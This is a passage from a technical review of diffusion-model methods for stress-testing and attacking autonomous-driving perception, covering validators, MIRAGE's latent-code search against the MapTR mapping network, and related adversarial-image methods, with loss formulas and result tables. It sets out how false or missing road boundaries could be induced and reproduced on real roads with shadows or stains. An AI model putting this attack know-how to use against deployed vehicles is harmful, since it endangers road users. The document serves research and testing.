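A mask prevents changes to the road more directly. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to place a simulated road in new surroundings. Its method, inpainting, keeps every road pixel and lets the diffusion model repaint the rest according to a prompt. The mask is exact because the simulator labels the pixels that show road. For real photographs, a segmentation network would have to produce the mask, and its mistakes would leave parts of the road unprotected.

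Protecting the road with a mask suits tests of whether a desert or forest beside the road distracts a driving system. It does not suit tests involving shadows or wet asphalt, because the mask prevents any change to the road surface. The mask also only partly protects the kerb, which lies at its edge. If the model repaints the pavement next to the kerb as asphalt, the road becomes wider even though no protected pixel has changed.

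The preserved road can also look out of place, for example when it keeps its daylight colours in a night scene. Baresi and colleagues therefore tested a version with a refinement step, which applies partial diffusion to the whole image at a noise level of 50%. This step can alter the road, so they guide it with a ControlNet that receives an edge map of the original image. The Canny edge detector produces this map by marking where brightness changes sharply. Stronger edge guidance preserves the road better but makes the images less varied and realistic.

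An edge map shows where an outline runs but not what it belongs to, so a shadow and a kerb may look the same. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the control picture is ambiguous and the prompt names no objects, the generator seems to interpret the shapes on its own. It could plausibly turn the shadow into a kerb. A worn lane line may have too little contrast to produce an edge. The edge map would then fail to preserve the lines that a mapping network is most likely to miss.

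### A validator and its errors

Using camera images from the Udacity driving simulator, Baresi and colleagues compared inpainting, inpainting with refinement, and a looser strategy called instruction-editing. In instruction-editing, a model named InstructPix2Pix receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn" and may alter any pixel.

Their validator runs a segmentation network on the original and edited images, keeps only the "road" class, and computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the two road shapes. It discards edited images that score below 0.9. To choose this threshold, they took 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns, and looked for a value that separated the three groups. The validator rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, less than 1% of the inpainted images and 12% of the refined ones.

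The validator detects a road that bends the wrong way, which is the error that matters most for a lane-keeping system. Like the road IoU, however, it can give a perfect score of 1 to an image in which a lane line has vanished. It also accepts moderate changes in road width. If the score behaves roughly like IoU, a road ten metres wide can lose one metre at the side and still pass.

Baresi and colleagues then compared the validator with human judgement. They chose 36 pairs of original and edited images per strategy, half of which had passed the validator, and asked participants whether both images showed the same road shape and direction of turn. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs.

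| | People: same road | People: different road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator passed the pair | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejected the pair | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, which they calculate by dividing the 3 wrongly passed pairs by all 87 pairs. A tester who uses the images that passed needs the error rate among those, which is 3 of 51, or 6%. The 3% figure also depends on how many rejected pairs the researchers chose for the survey. With only 51 passed pairs, the true error rate among passed images could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%, and it may differ between strategies. The table also leaves out the 21 pairs that people disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

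The opposite error was much more common. People judged that 16 of the 36 rejected pairs (44%) showed the same road. Baresi and colleagues treat these mistaken rejections as a loss of time, because the generator has to produce replacements. The rejections could also bias the test. The validator uses its own perception network, which may fail on an unusual but correct image of a road just as a driving system does. The validator would then discard some of the images that a tester most wants to find.

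The correct steering can also change while the road keeps its shape. Snow reduces friction, so a car may have to steer differently on the same bend. Baresi and colleagues excluded snowy and rainy conditions for this reason, although they did test a "winter" condition.

### The least realistic edits caused the most failures

Baresi and colleagues used the edited images to test four lane-keeping systems in closed loop, meaning that each steering command determined what the camera recorded next. The diffusion models needed between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, which is slow for a simulation of thousands of steps, so the researchers trained a faster network, a CycleGAN, to imitate each combination of strategy and condition. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a run by less than 2%. The 6% error rate does not necessarily apply to the images in these runs, because the survey participants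 judged images from the diffusion models.

The study selected nine conditions from an initial list of 52 and grouped them by how far the edited images were from the systems' training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the closest, autumn, desert and winter scenes were in between, and dust storm, forest and night scenes were the farthest. Four systems, nine conditions and three strategies gave 108 runs of 2,000 steps each. The table shows the total collisions and lane departures across the four systems.

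| Strategy | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The total is 600 failures, compared with 31 under the conditions built into the simulator. Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times more, but they do not adjust for the number of runs. The simulator also offers only a few conditions, such as rain, snow, fog and different times of day.

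Instruction-editing accounts for more than two-thirds of the failures. In a second survey, participants rated the realism of single images from 1 to 5, and they rated both forms of inpainting clearly higher than instruction-editing, and refinement slightly higher than plain inpainting. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the driving systems may have failed partly because the instruction-edited images look artificial. They also point out that these images are much further from the training data. An autoencoder trained on the original images had an average reconstruction error of up to 0.218 on instruction-edited images, but no more than 0.082 on either kind of inpainted image.

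Undetected changes to the road could also have contributed to the failures, since instruction-editing was the strategy that most often produced images the validator rejected. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how useful a generator is for testing. A generator that distorts images badly will make driving systems fail often, but this doesn't show that they would fail on a real road in autumn. Plain inpainting gives fewer failures but stronger evidence, because the CycleGAN learned from examples in which the road was copied from the original. The CycleGAN still redraws the whole image, so the road may have changed in these runs too. The 12 failures found with plain inpainting under familiar conditions are perhaps the most convincing.

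A smaller trial in CARLA, a simulator with city traffic, used InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with laser scans. The validator also checked pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, each at the threshold of 0.9. InterFuser had 25 red-light infractions and 3 collisions with vehicles in the edited scenes, and none in the unedited ones. The traffic-light check matters for the infraction count because driving through a light whose colour had been changed by an edit would not have been a mistake by InterFuser.

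### When an injected boundary looks real

MIRAGE conditions the generator on the true map, keeps the strength low and adds a text-direction loss that favours changes such as shadows. Wang and colleagues write that the conditioning ensures a consistent road topology, but they report neither a segmentation check nor a new annotation of the variants. They had two vision-language models judge whether each scene was plausible, but not whether it showed the same road as the original, so a variant with one lane fewer could pass.

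In boundary removal, some of the boundaries that the detector misses may be kerbs that the generator faded or painted over. A validator like Baresi and colleagues' could catch the worst cases, because a missing kerb often changes the outline of the road area, but it would not catch missing lane dividers.

Boundary injection raises a harder problem, because the search looks for an image in which MapTR predicts a boundary straight across the road, for example six metres ahead of the car. Wang and colleagues attribute their success to the generator's ability to "coherently synthesize boundary-like visual features across the scene". If any driver would recognise such a feature as a shadow, MapTR has made an error. But if a person would also see a kerb there, MapTR has mapped the image correctly, and the error is in the generator's image, which contradicts the map the generator was given.

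An attack on a real street can succeed even if it would fool people too. If someone paints a convincing kerb across the street, the street is still open, and a car that brakes for the paint has been deceived. A rendered image has no physical street to check against. The only reason to say that it contains no kerb is the map given to the generator, and the image may not match that map. The digital result therefore shows a deception only if someone could reproduce the marks on a road without building a kerb. Even this would not be enough for lane dividers, because painting a convincing divider on a road creates a real one.

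Wang and colleagues attribute the false boundaries mainly to synthesised boundary-like features, and the missing ones to shadow and texture cues. This suggests the objection applies more strongly to injection than to removal.

Human annotators could settle much of this. They would receive the shifted image G(z0 + d) and the unshifted rendering G(z0) in random order, without MapTR's output, and draw the boundaries they see. For injection, a boundary would count as a false detection only if MapTR detects it and the annotators do not draw it. For removal, a kerb would count as missed only if the annotators still draw it and MapTR does not detect it. A second mapping network could not replace the annotators, because it might make the same mistakes as MapTR. Wang and colleagues tested each attack on 100 scenes, so the check would require annotating 400 sets of six images.

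## How is the neighbourhood searched for a failure?

MIRAGE searches the latent neighbourhood with PGD, which pixel attacks also use, but adjusts the shift d of the latent code instead of the pixels. Wang and colleagues run 30 rounds per scene.

### One round of the search

Before the first round, the program encodes the six camera photographs, draws one noise array per camera and sets all six shifts to zero. Each round then has seven steps:

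1. Add each camera's shift to its code and mix the sum with that camera's noise at strength 0.3.
2. Denoise the result with the last 6 of 20 DDIM steps, using the true map, the prompt and the camera parameters.
3. Decode the six codes into images.
4. Run MapTR on the images to get one predicted map.
5. Compute the loss, which falls as the prediction approaches the failure that the attacker wants.
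6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of every shift.
7. Move each entry by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any entry that has passed 0.5 or −0.5 back to that limit.

An entry that moves in the same direction every round reaches its limit after 10 rounds, leaving 20 rounds to reverse steps that no longer help.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. An entry that represents a patch of sky and barely affects MapTR therefore moves as far in each round as an entry that represents the kerb. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues saw unguided searches warp the sky and building façades.

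The published algorithm returns the images from the last round, which the generator rendered before that round's step, so they reflect only 29 of the 30 steps. Images from an earlier round may also have had a lower loss. Keeping the images with the lowest loss so far would add almost no overhead.

### Fixed noise and an affordable gradient

The noise arrays stay the same for all 30 rounds. If they changed each round, a fall in the loss could come from the new noise rather than from the last step, and Wang and colleagues report that drawing new noise destabilises the search. The search could instead average the loss over several noise arrays in each round. This would favour shifts that work in many renderings, but each extra array would require another full rendering and another gradient.

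Computing the gradient is the most demanding part of the search. The program works backwards from the loss through MapTR, the decoder and the six denoising steps. Running the full 20 steps would more than triple the denoiser's work. The backward pass also normally requires keeping every network's intermediate results in memory. To save memory, Wang and colleagues use gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of these results and recomputes the others when needed.

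A search runs on two 40 GB A100 GPUs. One holds the denoiser and the text encoder, and the other holds the ControlNet branch, the decoder and MapTR. It takes about 8 minutes, or 16 seconds per round. The stated total for all reported experiments is about 50 GPU-hours, but the 200 main searches alone would take about 53 (200 × 8 minutes × 2 GPUs), so the total seems to leave out the baselines and the additional MIRAGE runs.

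Another saving makes the gradient inexact. In classifier-free guidance, Wang and colleagues send no gradient through the noise estimate computed without conditions (n̂₀), which halves the memory needed per denoising step. At a guidance scale of 2, the default in Gao and colleagues' MagicDrive, the combined estimate is 2n̂₁ − n̂₀, where n̂₁ is the estimate with conditions. Its gradient is 2∇n̂₁ − ∇n̂₀, but the program uses only 2∇n̂₁. If the two estimates respond similarly to a shift, the program roughly doubles the denoiser's contribution to the gradient. The search can still succeed, but it may miss failures that an exact gradient would find.

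Before MIRAGE, *DiffusionCLIP* (2021), a method for editing pictures to match a text, sent gradients through a chain of denoising steps. According to *Towards Real-time Text-driven Image Manipulation with Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2023), DiffusionCLIP uses the gradient to update the denoiser's weights. MIRAGE keeps the weights fixed and updates the code of one scene.

### The loss for removing boundaries

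For boundary removal, the loss has two terms:

L = λ₁ · mean(c_q) − λ₂ · mean(w_q · S_q)

The means are over all slots q that MapTR's decoder can fill with a map element. c_q is slot q's highest confidence across the three classes, S_q is the spread of its predicted points, and w_q is a weight that is larger for confident slots. λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

Minimising the first term lowers the confidences. For each class, MapTR outputs a raw score s, which the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns into a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose MapTR detects a kerb with a raw score of 0.49 and each round lowers this score by 0.15. The table shows what happens with a detection threshold of 0.3.

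| Rounds completed | Raw score | Confidence | Kerb on the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.620 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.473 | Yes |
| 8 | −0.71 | 0.330 | Yes |
| 9 | −0.86 | 0.297 | No |
| 12 | −1.31 | 0.212 | No |

The kerb disappears from the map in round 9, although its confidence falls by only 0.03. Averaged over 50 slots, that fall lowers the mean confidence by about 0.0006. Wang and colleagues apply a threshold only afterwards, when they count detections. The loss contains none, so the search goes on lowering the kerb's confidence after it has disappeared.

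The loss is therefore only loosely related to the number of missing boundaries. Lowering the scores of two kerbs from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the mean twice as much as lowering the scores of three kerbs from 0.35 to 0.25, but only the second change removes the kerbs. The term also treats all classes and places equally, so a crossing counts as much as a kerb, and a kerb 25 metres behind the car counts as much as one just ahead of it.

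The second term displaces the points. It contains the spread S_q, the mean squared distance of a shape's points from their own centre, with a minus sign, so the search favours a larger spread. The formula does not refer to the true map, although Wang and colleagues describe the aim as scattering the points away from the true map elements. For a straight boundary of length ℓ with evenly spaced points, the spread is roughly ℓ²/12. Stretching the boundary from 20 to 30 metres along its own line raises the spread from about 33 to 75 square metres, but moving it 2 metres sideways leaves the spread unchanged, even though the sideways move could affect a planner far more.

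### The loss for injecting a boundary

For boundary injection, the attacker chooses a position on the map, for example 6 metres ahead of the car, and a target line p* that runs straight across the road there. The program selects the K slots whose predicted shapes have their centres closest to that position. The loss is

L = Σ −ln(c_k) + Σ ‖p_k − p*‖² + γ · L_suppress

The sums run over the K selected slots, where c_k is slot k's confidence for the class "road boundary" and p_k is its list of predicted points.

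The first term, −ln(c), raises the confidence c. It is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.05, 1.2 at the detection threshold and 0.1 at 0.9. It suits slots that MapTR leaves empty, because its slope is steepest where confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.05, a small change in the raw score changes −ln(c) twenty times as much as it changes c, which the removal loss uses.

The second term moves the points onto the target line. It has no weight of its own in the formula, so its influence depends on the unit of length. A shape with 20 points, each 2 metres from its target, adds 80 to the loss if lengths are in metres, but only about 0.02 if the map's 60-metre length is scaled to 1.

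The third term, weighted by γ, lowers the confidence of competing detections. Wang and colleagues give no formula for it. If the competitors include real boundaries, the search may remove these while adding false ones, so the net change in the number of detections can understate how much the map has changed.

The detection count can also overstate the change. All K slots have the same target line, so a fully successful search would stack K boundaries on top of one another. These would count as K detections even though they form a single barrier for a planner.

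### Steering the search with a phrase

Neither loss limits how the scene may change. Wang and colleagues therefore add a term based on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. After training, the embeddings of a picture and a matching text point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar their directions are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

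Let V be the picture network, T the text network, x the original photograph and x′ the current variant. The CLIP direction loss is

L_CLIP = 1 − cos(v, t) + 0.5 · max(0, cos(v, u))

where v = V(x′) − V(x) is the change in the picture's embedding, t is the embedding of a target text and u that of a negative text. The target is either "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The negative text is "distorted cars, warped buildings, unnatural sky". The loss falls when the picture changes in the direction of the target and rises when it changes in the direction of the negative text. The program multiplies it by 0.3 or 0.5 and adds it to the attack loss.

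The idea comes from *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which used it to retrain an image generator from a description alone. Its target direction is the difference between the embeddings of two texts, for example "cat" minus "dog". MIRAGE uses the embedding of the target text with nothing subtracted, so the direction also includes what that text shares with any description of a road.

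If embeddings had only two numbers, one for "road" and one for "shadow", "a road with shadows" might be (1, 0.3). A change that only adds shadow, (0, 1), would have a cosine of 0.29 with this target, while a change that only makes the picture more road-like, (1, 0), would have a cosine of 0.96. Subtracting "a road", or (1, 0), from the target would leave (0, 0.3), and the cosines would become 1 for the shadow change and 0 for the road change. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the distortion may be smaller, but subtracting a source text such as "a road" would be an easy improvement.

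Gal and colleagues also measure the change between two generated images, one from the original generator and one from the retrained copy. MIRAGE compares the variant with the photograph instead of G(z0), the rendering without a shift, so v also includes changes from compression and redrawing.

CLIP is itself a neural network, and a search can fool it. When Gal and colleagues rewarded only agreement between the picture and the target text, training made small pixel changes that raised CLIP's score without producing the intended picture. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) describes this as a known problem. Gal and colleagues expected the direction loss to resist it because a retrained generator would have to fool CLIP on an endless variety of images. MIRAGE lacks this protection because it optimises the six images of one scene. However, its generator's weights are fixed,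 which provides a different protection, since Gal and colleagues observed that optimising a latent code under a fixed generator tends to keep images realistic.

Even if the search does not fool CLIP, the loss can only enforce agreement with a phrase. An image can match "a road with shadows" just as well when its shadows fall in two directions, or towards the sun, as when they are realistic. The cosine also does not depend on the length of v, so a barely visible change can score as well as a strong one. Fine detail may be lost before the image reaches CLIP. The standard version of the model that Wang and colleagues use takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a lane line four pixels wide in the original shrinks to about one.

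The CLIP loss discourages a poor match with the phrase but does not prevent one, because the search can accept a worse match if the attack loss falls by more. The program takes the sign of the combined gradient, so the CLIP loss can reverse the direction in which an entry moves but cannot make the step smaller. Wang and colleagues obtained their main injection result without the CLIP loss, so the plausibility of the changes in those scenes depends on the generator, its fixed inputs and the limit on the shift.

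The search could also shift the prompt's embedding, but in preliminary experiments this changed the whole scene. The prompt influences every part of every view, and none of its entries corresponds to a particular patch of road. Wang and colleagues report that changing the latent code also gave stronger gradients than changing the prompt's embedding. An attacker could alter the map too, but that would change the road that the variant is supposed to show.

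### Six cameras and one shadow

Each camera has its own shift, so a shadow in one view may not continue in the next. The map given to the generator contains no shadows, and no loss term requires them to line up. Wang and colleagues rely on MapTR's single predicted map to link the views, since its gradient flows back into all of them.

A joint gradient alters all the camera views to cause the same failure, but it does not ensure that they show the same street. For example, the search might darken a stretch of kerb in one view and leave the same stretch bright in another if contradictory evidence lowers MapTR's confidence most. MapTR would then fail on a combination of images that no real street could produce. Wang and colleagues do not measure how well the views agree.

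The generator also links the camera views, which their account omits. MagicDrive's denoiser passes features between neighbouring views, so if MIRAGE runs it unmodified, a shift in the front camera's code also affects the front-left image. This link is a learned tendency and does not guarantee that the views are geometrically consistent. Gao and colleagues also start all views from the same noise when they generate images, presumably to help the views agree, whereas MIRAGE draws separate noise for each camera.

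Camera views can conflict only where they overlap. Gao and colleagues give the rear camera a 120-degree field of view and the other five 70 degrees each, which adds up to 470 degrees, so about 110 of the 360 degrees around the car are visible to two cameras. Elsewhere, only one camera covers each piece of road, and the views only have to match at the edges. A tester could project the changes from two neighbouring views onto the ground and compare them where they overlap.

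### Who could run the search

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the mapping model and access to a driving-scene generator, but who never queries the planner and doesn't know how it weighs risks. The attacker runs the search on a computer, then reproduces the discovered condition on a real road, for example by projecting a shadow or staining the asphalt.

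They defend white-box access as the usual upper bound in security research, and argue that production models increasingly build on published architectures and pretrained weights. This is a reason to expect a car's model to resemble a public one. But a manufacturer that trains further on its own footage ends up with different weights, and an attacker without those weights can't be sure that a failure found on the public model will also occur on the car's. The attacker also needs photographs of the chosen street from the car's six camera positions, and a map of the street for the generator.

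Another obstacle is that the search optimises six images from a single moment. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 6 metres to an injected boundary in less than half a second, and its cameras see the marks from new angles as it moves. The loss has no term to make the false boundary persist from one frame to the next.

A developer faces fewer of these difficulties because it already has the weights, the recordings and often the maps. Wang and colleagues propose MIRAGE as an internal testing tool. Two GPUs could search about 180 moments a day at 8 minutes each. The developer could use the failures to decide which footage to collect next, add them to the training data or repeat them as tests after every update. The failures could also help define the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

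Because the loop has no planner, the removal search may spend its 30 rounds on boundaries that the car's path never approaches, and a developer would have to run the planner afterwards to find out which failures matter. As future work, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing MapTR in the loop with a driving model that computes the path directly from the camera images, so that the loss could measure unsafe driving itself.

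## What other ways of searching with a diffusion model exist?

MIRAGE shifts the latent code of a recorded scene and holds the map, the prompt and the noise fixed. Other diffusion attacks change the denoising steps, the prompt, the noise or the generator's weights. Researchers tested most of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that mostly show one labelled object. In these tests, an attack succeeds if a classifier names the wrong object. Adversarial flow matching (AFM) is closer to MIRAGE in subject because it attacks complete driving agents.

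### Nudging each denoising step

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) uses the victim model's gradient to push the image slightly towards a wrong answer at each denoising step. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) applies the same principle and derives how large the push should be.

A randomised sampler draws each less noisy array from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Huang and Tang look for arrays that are likely under this distribution and that the victim model also assigns to the wrong class. Near μ, they treat the log-probability of the wrong class as a straight line with gradient g. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ + σ²g. This leads to the update

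x′ = x + s · σ² · g

where x is the array from the sampler and s is a scale factor, set to 0.3. With a variance of 0.02 and a gradient of 5, an entry of 0.40 becomes 0.43. The pushes get smaller as denoising proceeds because the variance does.

After each full pass, ScoreAdv also adjusts the starting noise and runs again, for three passes in total. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with white-box access, it made the classifier ResNet-50 choose a specified wrong class in 97.6% of cases. The same attack images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. In Huang and Tang's test, AdvDiff reached 92.1% and 49.7%.

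The gradient passes through the victim model but not through the denoiser, so each step needs less memory than in MIRAGE. However, the classifier has to classify noisy inputs, although it was trained on clean photographs. Huang and Tang avoid this in their face-recognition attack by computing the gradient on an estimate of the clean image.

These methods can preserve content by copying in the parts of a reference photograph that matter most to the classifier's decision. This would be a poor way to preserve a road scene, because it might leave out the kerb if the kerb has little effect on the victim model's output.

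### Editing an inverted photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues describe DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2025). The method inverts a real photograph with DDIM, shifts the resulting noisy code so that a classifier fails, and denoises it. They also tried shifting the text embedding, but those images rarely fooled other classifiers.

Two further loss terms use the attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Cross-attention links each word of a caption to the image positions it describes, and the first term draws this attention away from the labelled object. Chen and colleagues reason that a generator trained on so many captioned pictures can also recognise objects, and that if it no longer recognises the labelled one, other classifiers probably won't either. The second term helps preserve the picture's structure by keeping self-attention, which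 links image positions to one another, close to that of the original image.

The cross-attention term could be counterproductive in road scenes. Reducing the generator's attention to a kerb may make the kerb less clear in the image, and a mapping network that misses it may then be right. The self-attention term suits road scenes better, although it preserves only the general layout, not a line's exact position in metres.

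Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA, 2023) also edits an inverted code but uses a shortcut called the skip gradient. It assumes that the finished code changes in fixed proportion to the starting code, which avoids differentiating through the denoising steps. A search that uses only the gradient's sign, as PGD does, then moves each entry of the starting code in the direction that would help the attack in the finished code. The shortcut saves memory but does not account for how the denoiser responds to a shift in the starting code, including whether it removes the shift.

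Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), ran DiffAttack and ACA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DiffAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 96.3% of them and took 32.2 seconds per image, while ACA fooled it on 88.8% and took 65.3 seconds. Huang and Tang measured 87.0% for DiffAttack on the same classifier, so a gap of a few points between results from different papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

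Diff-PGD (2023) is the method most similar to MIRAGE's loop. It runs ordinary PGD on the pixels, but in every round it adds noise to the altered photograph, removes the noise with a diffusion model and feeds the cleaned result to the victim model. The search therefore favours pixel changes whose effect survives denoising. MIRAGE instead shifts the latent code and, as Wang and colleagues describe, gives the denoiser a road map.

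*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains the denoiser's weights for each photograph, using a loss that combines the classifier's error with the pixel difference from the original. To save memory, it runs most of the denoising without gradients, stops at a random step and estimates the clean code from there in one jump. Retraining the generator to cause failures is a problem for realistic testing because the generator no longer represents only what it learned from real images. Its output could drift off the manifold while staying close to the photograph in pixels.

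### Optimising the prompt and the code together

*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) makes printable patches that hide people from object detectors. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and treats the embedding of "dog" as a variable. The search alternates between changing this embedding, which can turn the dog into another kind of object, and changing the starting latent code, which alters details within that kind.

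As printed, their formula clips every entry of the code to between −0.2 and 0.2, but only about 16% of the entries in an ordinary random draw lie in that range. They presumably clip the change to the code instead.

On the INRIA Person dataset, the patch lowered the average precision of the YOLOv2 detector to 4.37%, compared with 9.70% for the best earlier method. On the other five detectors, it beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 7.3 points.

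The search is unusually free when the target is a patch, because it doesn't matter whether the patch shows a dog or a bird. But in a street scene, the prompt describes what has to stay the same.

### Searching with only the final decision

A manufacturer may let an outside tester run its perception system without revealing weights or confidence scores. AdvDiffEdit, the method of Wang and Cullina, needs only a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether the attack has succeeded. It works as follows:

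1. Encode the photograph and mix it with a random noise array at a chosen strength.
2. Estimate the clean image with a single run of the denoiser, and ask whether it fools the classifier.
3. If it does not, try up to 50 noise arrays, then raise the strength and try again.
4. Once an array works, make small random changes to it, and keep those that bring the image closer to the photograph without losing the success.
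5. Denoise fully and ask again. If the classifier now answers correctly, start another pass from the new image at a lower strength.

The single-run estimate in step 2 saves time because full denoising takes many steps. But an attack that succeeds on the estimate can fail on the fully denoised image.

AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 in 96.8% of cases with about 1,000 queries and 24.1 seconds per image. Its images also fooled three other classifiers at an average rate of 59.5%, close to the 61.7% of DiffAttack, which uses gradients.

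Because shifting the code is equivalent to changing the noise, AdvDiffEdit searches much the same images as MIRAGE by a different method. But its limit on strength applies to each pass separately, and each new pass starts from the previous result, so the final image can differ from the photograph by more than a single pass would allow.

### A one-step attack on driving agents

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (AFM; Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that compute the car's path directly from sensor data. Its generator is a flow-matching model, a relative of the diffusion model. It learns the velocity (direction and speed) at which a noisy code must move to become the code of an image. Such models usually move the code in many small steps. AFM's network predicts the average velocity u from noise to image, so it can convert the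 noisy code z in one step by computing z − u(z). Each round of the search then runs the generator only once.

AFM encodes a photograph, inverts it in one step to a noisy code z, and adds one shift to the code and another to the velocity:

z_adv = (z + d₁) − (u(z + d₁) + d₂)

The limit on every entry of both shifts is 0.03. In the formula, the second shift, d₂, is subtracted from the finished code, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as steering the generator. Only the decoder processes d₂, so the generator cannot pull it back towards a natural image.

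The loss rewards any large change in the features extracted by the agent's Transformer, the network component that processes the image, whether or not that change causes a crash or a wrong turn. Features from the lower 45% of the image count three times as much because the road is usually there. This weighting concentrates the disturbance on the road, whereas a protective mask would keep it away. AFM also has no road map, so the lanes stay in place only because the permitted shifts are small.

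Zeng and colleagues call the attack gray-box because it needs the gradients of the Transformer but not the planning part behind it. They also write that an attacker only has to know that the agent contains a Transformer. This second claim holds only if images made with one agent also fool another.

They tested two agents on data from the CARLA simulator. TransFuser combines camera images with laser scans, and they attacked its camera input in complex scenes (dense traffic at junctions without signals) and common ones (highway driving). SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, uses a language model to process the image features and choose the path. They attacked it in day and night scenes. An attack counted as successful if it made the agent collide, leave the road or deviate from its lane by more than a set threshold.

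The table shows success rates in percent. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how closely the altered image resembles the original, with 1 meaning identical. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD. PerC-AL and NCF alter colours in ways meant to be hard to notice.

| Attack | TransFuser, complex | TransFuser, common | SimLingo, day | SimLingo, night | SSIM (SimLingo, day) | Seconds per image (SimLingo, day) |
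|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.0 | 89.7 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 0.745 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 85.0 | 92.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 0.795 | 1.8 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 0.939 | 10.0 |
| PerC-AL | 99.3 | 97.1 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 0.973 | 10.8 |
| NCF | 7.3 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 24.7 | 0.917 | 4.5 |
| AFM | 69.4 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 0.961 | 6.8 |

PGD succeeded more often than AFM in all four settings and was faster, but AFM's changes are harder to see. AFM also clearly beats DiffAttack on both counts. Zeng and colleagues state that AFM also had the best SSIM on SimLingo by day, but PerC-AL scored higher in their table.

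Transfer was much weaker. AFM images made with SimLingo caused TransFuser to fail in 12.82% of cases, compared with 12.61% for DiffAttack and 8.40% for PGD. All the percentages in this test fit a sample of 476 images, which would mean that AFM caused 61 failures and DiffAttack 60.

In the other direction, AFM reached 46.7%, behind PGD at 50.7%. All six attacks fell between 45.0% and 50.7%, although they alter images in very different ways. NCF did better with images made for TransFuser (45.0%) than when it attacked SimLingo directly. SimLingo may react badly to many kinds of altered image. Zeng and colleagues do not report a control with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much the optimisation contributes. Their results therefore give little support to the idea that knowing an agent contains a Transformer is enough.

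They also let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes while altering every tenth frame. Without an attack, it completed all ten.

| Attack | Route completed (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Collisions (average) | Routes on which the car got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| PGD | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 70 |
| PerC-AL | 10.6 | 26.1 | 1.4 | 50 |
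| NCF | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| AFM | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |

Zeng and colleagues argue that low route completion can be misleading, since a car that never moves, as under NCF, completes none of its route but also avoids collisions. The car left the road most often under AFM, which supports their claim that AFM misdirects the agent. But PGD and FGSM caused more collisions than AFM, and the car got stuck on six of ten routes under AFM, only one fewer than under DiffAttack.

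The attack is also far from practical on a moving car. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, while AFM needs almost seven seconds for one image. The attacker would also have to intercept the camera's images, as with pixel noise. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing the patterns on roadside objects but did not test this. A more basic limitation for finding failures on ordinary roads is that AFM is designed to make changes nobody notices, so it does not identify a shadow or a wet surface that an engineer could look for.

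### Does naturalness cost success?

Yan and colleagues argue that existing attacks trade off naturalness against effectiveness. Requiring images to look more natural leaves fewer to search, so the strongest failure among them can only stay the same or get weaker. This must be true if the search always finds the strongest failure, but real searches stop after a limited number of rounds, so the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

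Experiments that tighten the limit on a single method support the argument. Wang and Cullina varied AdvDiffEdit's maximum strength, with and without about 1,000 extra queries to make the result look cleaner.

| Highest strength allowed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without extra refinement (%) | 5.6 | 35.5 | 75.4 | 97.3 |
| Success with extra refinement (%) | 5.4 | 30.7 | 72.4 | 93.7 |

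At a redrawing strength of 0.3, the value MIRAGE uses, a search without gradients almost always failed. Refinement, the final clean-up, lowered the success rate by at most five points, so the limit on redrawing mattered far more. Huang and Tang, and Zeng and colleagues, also found that allowing larger changes made more attacks succeed but reduced image quality.

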